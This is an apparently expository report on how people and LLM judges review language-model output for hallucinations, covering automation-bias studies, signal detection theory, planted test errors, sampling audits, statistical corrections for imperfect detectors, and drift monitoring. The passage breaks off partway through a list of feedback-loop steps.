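In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew little about the subject they were checking. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of the four right. Participants first answered on their own, then questioned the model as much as they liked before giving a final answer.

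Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's was 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

Each participant had one question that the model got wrong, which makes 192 chances to catch an error. Participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how they had done it:

- In 20 cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation.
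- In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both.
- The other 12 included participants who learned nothing useful, a few who seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and one who already knew the answer.

Skilful questioning therefore explains a catch in only 40 of 192 cases (21%). Looking for contradictions, like using sampling-based detectors, also can't catch an error that the model makes consistently.

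Participants also failed to accept some correct answers. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that the model got right. They lost about 103 correct answers this way and gained 72 by catching errors.

Automation bias and the more general confirmation bias may have contributed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief, including the belief that the model is usually right. Participants could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but talking to the model usually made them more confident in its original answer even when it was wrong. They typically raised the odds they gave that answer about 4.5-fold when it was right and about 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

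In the other experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They had much more time: after reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning, they spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Participants who received no further help were right 74% of the time, and their research tended to make them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

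At $36 an hour, 20 minutes of checking costs $12, and here it did not improve accuracy over accepting every answer. The participants may still have caught many errors. If they caught 30%, for example, they must have changed about 11% of correct answers to wrong ones to finish at 74% accuracy.

An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model could outperform both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that some participants probably knew things the model didn't. On general-knowledge questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants could have achieved part of their success by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model, a strategy that helps less as models learn more.

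Recchia and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. This supports routing each kind of question to whichever is better at it, as learning to defer tries to do.

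### Experts can be misled too

A 2023 experiment tested how suggestions from a simulated AI affected readers of mammograms. It did not involve language models, but it became a standard example of automation bias in medicine. Sánchez (2026) reviews it with later research in *Augmentation or erosion?* and reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were incorrect.

Sánchez also covers a trial of physicians trained in AI literacy. Wrong advice from a language model still misled them, so knowing that models make mistakes doesn't seem to be enough protection. In a separate randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently underused the model's good answers, which is a different problem from accepting bad ones.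 Sánchez considers the evidence of harm provisional because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study by Dissanayake and colleagues in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident while missing silent defects, which are faults that produce no error message. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. For example, someone checking a program that calculates refunds might confirm that it runs but not try an order just outside the return period.

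Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A person who reads only the final report won't see that evidence.

### Ability and readiness to reject

A catch rate alone can't show how good a reviewer is, because someone who rejected every output would catch every error. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (how well a reviewer can tell flawed outputs from sound ones) from the criterion (how suspicious the reviewer has to be before rejecting an output).

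The theory treats each output as giving the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects everything above the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

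Suppose Ana catches 60% of errors and rejects 5% of sound outputs, while Ben catches 80% and rejects 15%. Both have a d′ of about 1.9, which means they distinguish errors from sound outputs about equally well. Ben catches more errors only because he rejects outputs more readily, and Ana could match him by lowering her criterion for rejection.

In conversations with GPT-3.5, participants in Recchia and colleagues' study caught 37.5% of the errors and failed to accept about 18% of the correct answers. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished errors from correct answers, of only about 0.6. Telling them to be stricter would have been a poor solution, because catching 70% of the errors at the same d′ would have meant rejecting about 47% of the correct answers.

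Doing the same calculation for the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study would require the share of the 14 sound drafts that they made worse. Separating sensitivity from criterion helps in choosing a remedy, because reviewers with low sensitivity need better evidence or more knowledge of the subject, while those with good sensitivity but a high criterion may only need different instructions.

### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

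Signal detection theory also predicts that people will miss more errors when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed error as no worse than a rejected sound output. They should reject only what is more likely to be flawed than sound. If sound outputs have an average suspicion of 0 and p is the share of outputs with errors, the best criterion is:

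criterion = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

As errors become rarer, the second term grows and the reviewer must be more suspicious of an output before rejecting it. The table shows this effect for a reviewer whose d′ stays at 2.

| Share of outputs with an error | Errors caught | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 3.9% | 27% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 23% | 0.3% |

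False alarms have the same effect. When a reviewer reads only flagged outputs, the share that contain errors equals the detector's precision. In the running example, precision fell from 20% to 3.9% when the model improved and the detector stayed the same. The theory predicts that the reviewer's catch rate would fall from 62% to 27%, even with the same ability and effort.

Four of the 18 drafts the physicians reviewed (22%) contained errors, as did 25% of the answers shown to Recchia and colleagues' participants. If drafts in everyday use contain far fewer errors, reviewers may catch an even smaller share of them. Neither experiment varied the error rate, so the size of this effect in this kind of work is unknown.

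Breast screening suggests that people can catch most cases of something rare. Sánchez reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which about seven women in 1,000 had a cancer that was found at screening or before the next round. Standard reading by two people caught 73.8% of cancers and wrongly recalled 1.5% of healthy women. Treated as one reader, the pair had a d′ of about 2.8. A reader with the same d′ who gave both kinds of mistake equal weight would catch only about 36% of cancers. Screening readers catch twice as many because they treat a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary recall. An organisation may be able to shift its reviewers' criterion similarly by telling them how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

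Instructions won't help if reviewers have stopped reading carefully. Someone who has read 25 sound answers in a row may skim the next, which lowers their sensitivity. Recchia and colleagues cite a systematic review that found that automation bias worsens under cognitive load, and Sánchez notes that vigilance falls with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. False alarms add to that load. This evidence concerns workload in general. An experiment with people reviewing language-model output would still have to separate lost attention from the change in criterion.

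### Testing the remedies

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments in which people used AI for shopping, medical information and other tasks. Attempts to stop people from relying on wrong answers can fail because people don't become suspicious, don't check or check badly, or find a problem and rely on the answer anyway. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer, so the cause of a failure is often unclear. The participants were users trying to finish a task, so people whose job is to review output may behave differently.

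#### Sources and explanations

Showing sources appears to help, because sources make answers easier to check. In the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything to check it against.

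When the shop chatbot tells customers they have 30 days to return goods, the useful evidence is the policy sentence that sets the limit at 14 days. A paragraph arguing that 30 days is correct could do harm. In another experiment, however, measures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI overall without reducing the influence of particular false claims.

#### Warnings and highlights

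General warnings have weak and mixed effects. Telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how far they followed its diagnostic advice. More specific information seems more useful. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. With a note that the model often confuses old and new return policies, for example, a reviewer would know where to look.

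Highlighting doubtful words has also changed people's behaviour in experiments, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Reviewers may assume that unmarked text is correct. Suppose a reviewer catches a third of errors without highlights. With highlights, they catch 60% of errors in marked text but only 10% elsewhere. If the detector marks half of all errors, the overall catch rate is 35%, hardly an improvement. This assumption about the detector isn't extreme, since the one in vLLM's example misses nearly half of hallucinations. A team testing highlighting should plant errors in both marked and unmarked text and measure each catch rate separately.

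#### Judging before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, for example by having them commit to their own judgement first. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that it can reduce over-reliance on AI.

People who answer a question themselves before consulting the model can still fail to correct most of its errors. All of Recchia and colleagues' participants answered first, and those in the GPT-3.5 experiment corrected only 37.5% of the model's errors. The study had no comparison group that skipped this step, so it's unclear whether participants would have done worse without it. Answering first also suits a yes-or-no decision better than a long draft, since a physician who writes a full reply first loses the time the draft was supposed to save.

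#### Arguments for both answers and guided research

Half of the participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment read an argument for each of the two answers before talking to the model. They shifted less towards the model's answer, raising its odds about 2.9-fold compared with 5-fold for the others. They were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, with no matching loss on those it got right. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned test found no reliable improvement. The benefit on questions the model got wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

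In the experiment with GPT-4, half the participants received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. One list included looking up the two Lojban verbs on which a translation depended. Subject experts judged that, for each wrong answer, at least one item on the list could lead a non-expert towards the truth. But participants with the lists were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Participants may have spent their 20 minutes on the many items that were less useful.

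#### Planted test errors

A team can add outputs with known errors to the review queue and remove them before release. This lets the team measure the catch rate continuously, using an approach similar to the one Biro and colleagues used once. It may also raise the catch rate by making errors more common in the queue.

In the running example with the improved model, reviewers read 1,035 flagged answers a day, 40 of which contain hallucinations. Adding 200 planted errors would raise the share of errors in the queue from 3.9% to about 19%. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, signal detection theory predicts that the catch rate would rise from 27% to about 61%, so reviewers would catch about 14 more real hallucinations a day. At $100 each, that would prevent about $1,400 of harm. The extra reviews would cost $600, and reviewers would also reject about 40 more sound answers. Planting errors would therefore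 save money only if each of those rejections cost less than about $20.

All of this depends on reviewers being unable to recognise the planted errors. If they can, they may become stricter only with the test items.

#### A second reviewer

The results for the 20 physicians give a rough estimate of how much a second reader would help. If 13 physicians missed an error, the chance that two picked at random would both miss it is 13/20 × 12/19, or 41%. If 15 missed it, the chance is 55%. A second physician would therefore reduce the share of errors missed from about two-thirds to roughly half, but would double the total reading time.

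This assumes that the two physicians work separately and that the clinic keeps any correction either of them makes. A second physician who can see the first one's approval may trust it, just as people trust the model. Adding a second physician also adds another chance of introducing an error into a correct draft.

### When the overseer is another model

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge overseeing other models becomes too trusting when it is given a detailed account of how the work was done. The subjects were five language models, and no people judged the same items.

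Each of the 19 tasks was to find a restaurant that met several requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. The overseer saw the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke one requirement. The researchers varied only the explanation that came with the recommendation and the labels on the excerpts. Some recommendations had no explanation, while others had a short summary or a step-by-step description of how the assistant had checked every requirement. In the most elaborate version, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked one requirement, and when the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it broke.

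With unlabelled excerpts, overseers rejected 60% of correct recommendations when given a detailed account and 39% when given none. They caught nearly all the wrong recommendations either way (100% and 99%). Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones barely changed, so the detailed accounts had mainly made them more willing to reject recommendations.

With unlabelled excerpts, Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 96% when there was the most elaborate one. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 22% and 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so the confidence scores did not help identify its mistakes.

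About 60% of the false alarms included a complaint that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. When Chen and colleagues labelled each excerpt with the restaurant's name, this complaint disappeared and Qwen's rejection rate for the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. In the three models most prone to false alarms, rejections still rose with the level of detail, often because no review confirmed that a requirement was met.

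In Chen and colleagues' test, where half the recommendations were wrong, adding a detailed account would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 3% of recommendations were wrong and overseers made mistakes at the same rates, that figure would rise to nearly 500. However, overseers always had the excerpt that revealed the error in front of them, so a persuasive account might still lead them to miss errors that take more work to find.

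## Sampling audits: measuring missed errors and false alarms in live use

Researchers who plant errors in a set of outputs know what reviewers should find. In live traffic the errors aren't known beforehand, so an organisation has to pay people to check outputs, and it usually has them check the ones its detector flagged.

Suppose the team in the running example reads all 1,210 flagged answers and judges each one correctly. It finds 240 hallucinations, so the detector's precision is about 20%. But the team can't calculate the false negative rate, because it doesn't know how many hallucinations are among the 8,790 unflagged answers, which nobody read.

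*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes an audit of 606 flagged items from answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were real hallucinations, 235 were mistakes by the automatic verifier, and 87 were mismatches between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Precision was 47%, or 61% if the mismatches count as correct flags. Checking more flagged items would make these figures more exact, but it wouldn't show how many hallucinations the verifier missed.

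### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. A biopsy shows whether a man has cancer, but doctors recommend one only if his PSA level is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

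*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that ignoring unverified cases makes a test look more sensitive and less specific than it is. In the running example, a team that counted only the answers it had checked would calculate a recall of 100% (240 of 240) and a false positive rate of 100% (970 of 970). Including customer complaints doesn't solve the problem. If customers report 10 of the 60 missed hallucinations, the team knows of 250 and may conclude that recall is 96%, when it is 80%.

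The mistake is common even among specialists. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

### The unflagged sample

Lawyers use an elusion test to address the same problem. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection too large to read, so it uses search terms or software to find them. The test checks a random sample of the documents left behind for relevant ones. In a US patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan, described by the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed over whether the plaintiff had produced all the relevant emails, and the plaintiff had to redo part of its production and conduct an elusion test. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a guide to document-review software, calls the elusion rate the "error rate of the discard pile".

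For a hallucination detector, the discard pile is the 8,790 answers it let through. Suppose the team draws 300 of them at random and finds two hallucinations:

1. The error rate in the sample is 2 ÷ 300, or 0.67%.
2. Applied to all 8,790 unflagged answers, that is about 59 missed hallucinations.
3. Reviewers found 240 hallucinations among the flagged answers, so recall is about 240 ÷ (240 + 59), or 80%.

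This estimate is almost exactly right, but the team can't know that. With two errors in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 0.1% to 2.4%, so the detector could have missed between 7 and 210 hallucinations that day, and its recall could be between 53% and 97%.

The interval needs an exact method. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found that the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, often gives unreliable intervals for recall. Here, that approximation would give a range from below zero to 1.6%, so the team would put the worst case at 140 missed hallucinations instead of 210.

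The false positive rate is much easier to estimate precisely. The team knows that 970 flags were wrong, and the number of sound answers is between about 9,550 and 9,750, depending on how many hallucinations the detector missed. The rate is therefore close to 10% across that range.

An elusion rate of 0.67% means little without the number of hallucinations found. If 0.67% of all answers were wrong and the detector flagged 1,210 at random, the unflagged answers would have the same error rate, but recall would be only 12%.

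Medical statisticians make a similar calculation with the Begg–Greenes correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the proportions found among verified patients to estimate how many unverified patients have the condition. The correction can't make up for information missing from the sample. The simulation study that gives the PSA example found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, and the team has found only two false negatives.

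#### Errors that reviewers approved

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal-document specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can make recall look too high. It recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already accepted or rejected.

The same applies to reviewers of model output. If they catch 70% of the 240 flagged hallucinations, they stop 168 and approve 72. The pipeline then stops 168 of 300 hallucinations, or 56%. A team that counts only the estimated 60 hallucinations the detector missed as errors will put the figure at 74%, because it leaves out the other 72. To estimate that number, someone has to recheck a sample of the flagged answers that reviewers approved. Rechecking a sample of the answers they blocked would show how often they block sound ones.

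### Getting more from each check

At five minutes per answer, checking 300 answers takes 25 hours. Dimm argues that combining an elusion sample with a separate estimate of the total number of errors takes as much reading as estimating recall directly, because both quantities then come from samples. In the running example, reviewers already read every flagged answer, which helps a little. A random sample of 300 answers from all traffic would contain about nine hallucinations. If the detector had flagged seven of them, the interval for recall would run from 40% to 97%.

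#### Pooling days

The simplest way to narrow the interval is to combine samples from several days. If reviewers checked 300 answers a day for ten days, they would find about 20 missed hallucinations in 3,000 answers. The interval for the number missed per day would narrow to between 36 and 90, and the interval for recall to between 73% and 87%.

If traffic varies, the team needs to weight each day's result by the number of unflagged answers that day. If it checks 300 of them daily, each checked answer represents 40 on a day with 12,000 unflagged answers, but only 20 on a day with 6,000. Pooling also assumes that the detector's performance stayed much the same throughout, so if the team introduced a new model on day six, the pooled rate describes neither the old system nor the new one.

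#### Sampling more near the threshold

Missed hallucinations probably have higher detector scores than most sound answers, so they should be more common just below the flagging threshold. Suppose the 8,790 unflagged answers divide as follows, and the team checks 150 from each group.

| Detector score | Answers | Missed hallucinations | Answers checked | Answers each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
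| Just below the threshold | 1,800 | 45 | 150 | 12 |
| Lower | 6,990 | 15 | 150 | 46.6 |

The team will find about four errors, twice as many as in a simple random sample of 300. If it forgets to reweight them, it will calculate an error rate of 1.3% and estimate 117 missed hallucinations a day, nearly double the real number. To correct this, the team should multiply each error by the number of answers it represents. If it finds four errors near the threshold, where each sampled answer represents 12, and none below, the estimate is 4 × 12, or 48 missed hallucinations a day.

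On average, this design is as precise as checking about 430 answers at random. The improvement is limited because each error found in the lower group adds 47 to the estimate. The team still can't skip that group, because it contains the hallucinations that the detector rates as most likely to be sound.

Content platforms use more elaborate sampling audits. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019) describes how YouTube samples videos to estimate how many break its rules. Uniform samples contain too few violations for an accurate estimate, so YouTube selects likely violations more often and corrects for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

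Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily audit at Pinterest. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to:

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant gives every item some chance of selection, even if the risk model doesn't flag it. The estimate weights each item by its views divided by its chance of selection. A poor risk model therefore widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the result. An organisation auditing chatbot answers could replace views with the harm an error would do.

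Extreme weights can make the estimate depend on a few items. Dobi and colleagues therefore oversample risky content only as much as they need to find enough violations, and they keep the effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted items that would be as informative) above a minimum. After each batch of human labels, *Active Measurement* retrains the model that chooses the sample, while keeping the overall estimate unbiased.

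### Recovering the hallucination rate from the flag rate

An organisation that already knows its detector's error rates can estimate how many answers are wrong without reading any more. The detector flags hallucinated answers at a rate equal to its recall, and sound answers at its false positive rate:

flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In the running example, that is 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1, or 12.1%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Substituting it and solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for estimating disease rates from imperfect tests:

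base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

If 12.1% of answers are flagged, with a recall of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the base rate is (0.121 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges and gives confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In its formulas, a positive is an answer that the judge accepts as correct, but the denominator is the same.

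That denominator, called Youden's J, measures how much better than chance the detector is. A perfect detector has a J of 1, and one that flags sound and hallucinated answers equally often has a J of 0. The correction divides any error in the flag rate by J. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.4 points at a J of 0.7 and 10 points at a J of 0.1.

The correction can be unreliable even with a good J if hallucinations are rare, because most flags are then false alarms. If the team in the running example believes its false positive rate is 9% instead of 10%, it will calculate a base rate of 4.4%. If it believes the rate is 11%, it will calculate 1.6%. Any assumed false positive rate above 12.1% gives a negative base rate.

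At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled content, so its mistakes affect the audit too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports will be false. They usually publish the uncorrected figure, but correct it when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. In the running example, the false positive rate is more than eight-tenths of the flag rate, so the correction is essential but very uncertain.

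*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of the same paper make similar comments. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of comments, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 of them. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones. With only three false positives, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from about 1% to 9%. The correction also assumes that GPT-5.4 is as accurate on the other pairs as on those 164.

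With a limited number of human labels, estimating the hallucination rate from those labels alone may be better than correcting a model judge's verdicts for its errors. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which their corrected estimate is more precise. If the judge's recall and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the answers are wrong, and about 97% when only 3% are. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met these conditions, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

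### Combining many automatic verdicts with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the average error of the automatic verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific measurements, such as counts that a model makes from images. For hallucinations, it works as follows:

1. The detector checks all 10,000 answers and flags 12.1%.
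2. People check 1,000 answers drawn at random from all traffic, flagged or not.
3. In this sample, the detector flags 121 answers and people find 30 hallucinations, so the flag rate is too high by 9.1 percentage points.
4. The team subtracts 9.1 from 12.1 and gets an estimate of 3%.

Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, combining the detector's output with human labels doesn't require separate estimates of recall and specificity. But if the detector often disagrees with people, its errors add noise. In the running example, they disagree on about 10% of answers, while only 3% contain hallucinations, so the combined estimate is less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

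*PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give the automatic verdicts:

estimate = share wrong in the human sample + λ × (flag rate in all traffic − flag rate in the human sample)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is the same as the original method when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the detector is biased, so auditors can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval. In the running example, that value is about 0.19.

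The table shows the 95% margin of error when people check 1,000 answers, assuming the detector has checked far more. The right-hand column uses Claude Opus 4.7's results on real peer reviews in *HalluPeer*. That column is only an illustration because the model's recall was measured on just 20 hallucinated reviews.

| Method | Running example (3.0% wrong) | Claude on peer reviews (1.7% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
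| Human labels alone | ±1.06 points | ±0.81 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.69 points | ±0.51 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.91 points | ±0.45 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.98 points | ±0.43 points |

With the running example's detector, even the best method makes 1,000 labels only as informative as about 1,150. With a detector that had Claude's error rates, they would be as informative as about 3,500. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and the order of the three corrections here is consistent with that result.

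#### Reusing old labels

Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan–Gladen estimator for cases where the human labels come from a different period or set of answers. If the base rate doubles to 6% while the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same, the flag rate rises to 14.2%. Subtracting last month's 9.1-point correction gives 5.1%, which is too low, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 6%.

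This advantage disappears if the detector's error rates have changed as well, which can easily happen when a different model writes the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, used as the judge, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (a J of 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (0.38).

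The uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated the lead at 15 points. No correction can fully make up for a judge this poor. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its interval for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

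For routine monitoring, drawing a fresh random sample each week is safer than using either method with old labels. If the detector is good enough, its verdicts can then narrow the interval slightly.

### When reviewers disagree

Mistakes by the people checking a sample bias both of the detector's measured error rates, as mistakes in benchmark labels do. Suppose the checkers catch 70% of hallucinations and wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as hallucinated. If they checked a full day's output, they would mark 178 of the flagged answers and 129 of the unflagged ones as hallucinated. The detector's measured recall would be 58% instead of the true 80%, and its measured false positive rate would be 10.6% instead of 10%.

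Most of the fall in recall comes from the 87 sound answers in the unflagged pile that reviewers wrongly mark as hallucinations. The same kind of error may have inflated Ren's higher estimates of missed hallucinations.

Reviewers can make a detector's recall look too high. They may read unflagged answers less carefully because they expect few errors, as signal detection theory would predict. Suppose they catch 70% of the flagged hallucinations but only 35% of the unflagged ones, and never mark a sound answer as a hallucination. A detector with a true recall of 80% would then have a measured recall of 89%. To prevent this, the team can mix flagged and unflagged answers in one queue and hide the detector's verdict. Planting some known errors in the same queue would show how many hallucinations the reviewers miss.

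#### Measuring agreement

Double labelling, in which two people check the same outputs independently, helps estimate how reliable the labels are. The simplest statistic is the share of outputs on which they agree, but this is misleading when hallucinations are rare. Suppose each person marks three of 300 unflagged answers as wrong, with only one answer in common. They agree on 296 of the 300 answers, or 98.7%, even though they disagree on four of the five that at least one of them marked as wrong.

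Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark 1% of answers at random would agree 98.02% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.9867 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Small samples make kappa uncertain too. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of whether models disclose their failures, a blind second reading of 48 outputs matched the existing labels on 44, giving a kappa of 0.85 with an interval from 0.68 to 0.97. Agreement can also vary between groups of outputs. In a separate check, the detector's labels matched a person's on 40 of 42 outputs from the groups selected for admissions of failure, but on only 40 of the other 55 outputs.

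#### Settling disagreements

In adjudication, a more expert person decides the disputed cases. This takes little time for an unflagged sample, because checkers will mark only about five of 300 answers. The expert can review all five and remove most of the wrongly marked ones. To find errors that both checkers overlooked, the expert also has to read some of the answers that neither marked.

Some disputes come from an unclear definition rather than carelessness. In the cardiology audit, precision ranged from 47% to 61% depending on how the 87 mismatches were counted. The team should write down its decision and apply it to later samples, or the measured rate may change just because a different expert is on duty. Dropping the disputed cases would make the detector look better than it is if those are also the cases it is most likely to get wrong.

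Dobi and colleagues use adjudication when the violation rate suddenly rises, because label errors tend to push a low rate upwards. Before accepting the rise as real, they have the language model relabel the same items and send those with the most influence on the estimate to experts.

### Tracking the rates over time

A team that checks only flagged outputs can fail to notice that its detector has got worse. For example, new product documents might make the model hallucinate more often, in ways the detector is worse at recognising.

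| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 300 | 400 |
| Detector's recall | 80% | 60% |
| Hallucinations flagged | 240 | 240 |
| False alarms | 970 | 960 |
| Flag rate | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Precision | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Hallucinations missed | 60 | 160 |

Reviewers have the same amount of work and find the same number of errors. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates even suggests a slight improvement, from 3.0% to 2.9%. But the detector now misses nearly three times as many hallucinations as before.

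A sample of unflagged outputs would reveal the change. With 300 checks a day, the average number of errors found daily rises from about two to between five and six. If the team investigates whenever it finds six or more in a day, it will have a false alarm about once every 54 days. It has a 46% chance of noticing the change on the first day and about an 84% chance within three days.

Changes in reviewers' behavior are harder to interpret. The share of flags they overturn rises if the detector gets worse, but also if the model improves and there are fewer real errors to flag. A fall in average review time could mean reviewers have become more skilled or have stopped reading carefully. The team can tell which by checking whether the share of planted errors that reviewers catch has changed.

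#### Languages, topics and severity

A detector's recall can vary widely between types of hallucination. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested a detector on general-knowledge questions at a threshold that allowed a false positive rate of up to 30%. The detector caught 66% of hallucinations overall, but 92% of one type and only 58% of another. If the second type became more common, overall recall would fall even if the detector stayed the same.

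A single random sample is often too small to measure the error rate in each group of answers. If 5% of answers are in Spanish, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if reviewers find no errors in those 15, the one-sided 95% binomial upper bound on the error rate is 18%. Serious errors are even harder to find. If five of the 60 daily misses could cause serious harm, a daily sample of 300 would include one about every six days.

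The team should take extra samples of the languages and topics where errors would do the most harm, and reweight them when calculating the overall rate. It can then break down the same sample in several ways, as Pinterest does by region, content age and where on the site people saw the content. With many breakdowns, some groups will look alarming by chance. Among 20 groups with no real change, on average one will fall outside its 95% range.

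#### After a change to the system

A new model, prompt or set of source documents can alter both the base rate and the detector's error rates, so the team should take a larger sample right after the change instead of waiting for routine samples to add up. Checking 3,000 unflagged answers would give the same precision as ten days of routine samples but would take 250 hours, so the team might do this on a small share of traffic before releasing the change to everyone.

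A replacement detector takes less work to test because the team can run it on answers that people have already labelled, provided that those answers came from a random sample of all traffic and are still typical of it. When the model that writes the answers changes, people have to label new answers. An update to the source documents can make old labels wrong. If a shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30, an answer of "30 days" that reviewers marked as a hallucination last month is correct today.

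## Field trials: retraining systems on reviewers' corrections

An organisation can use the answers that people have labelled to improve the system as well as to measure it. A careful feedback loop has nine steps:

1. Reviewers record a verdict on each answer, the reason for it and any corrected text.
2. A second person or an expert settles disagreements.
3. The team looks for wrong labels and fixes or removes them.
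4. It adds randomly chosen answers, including some that the detector passed.
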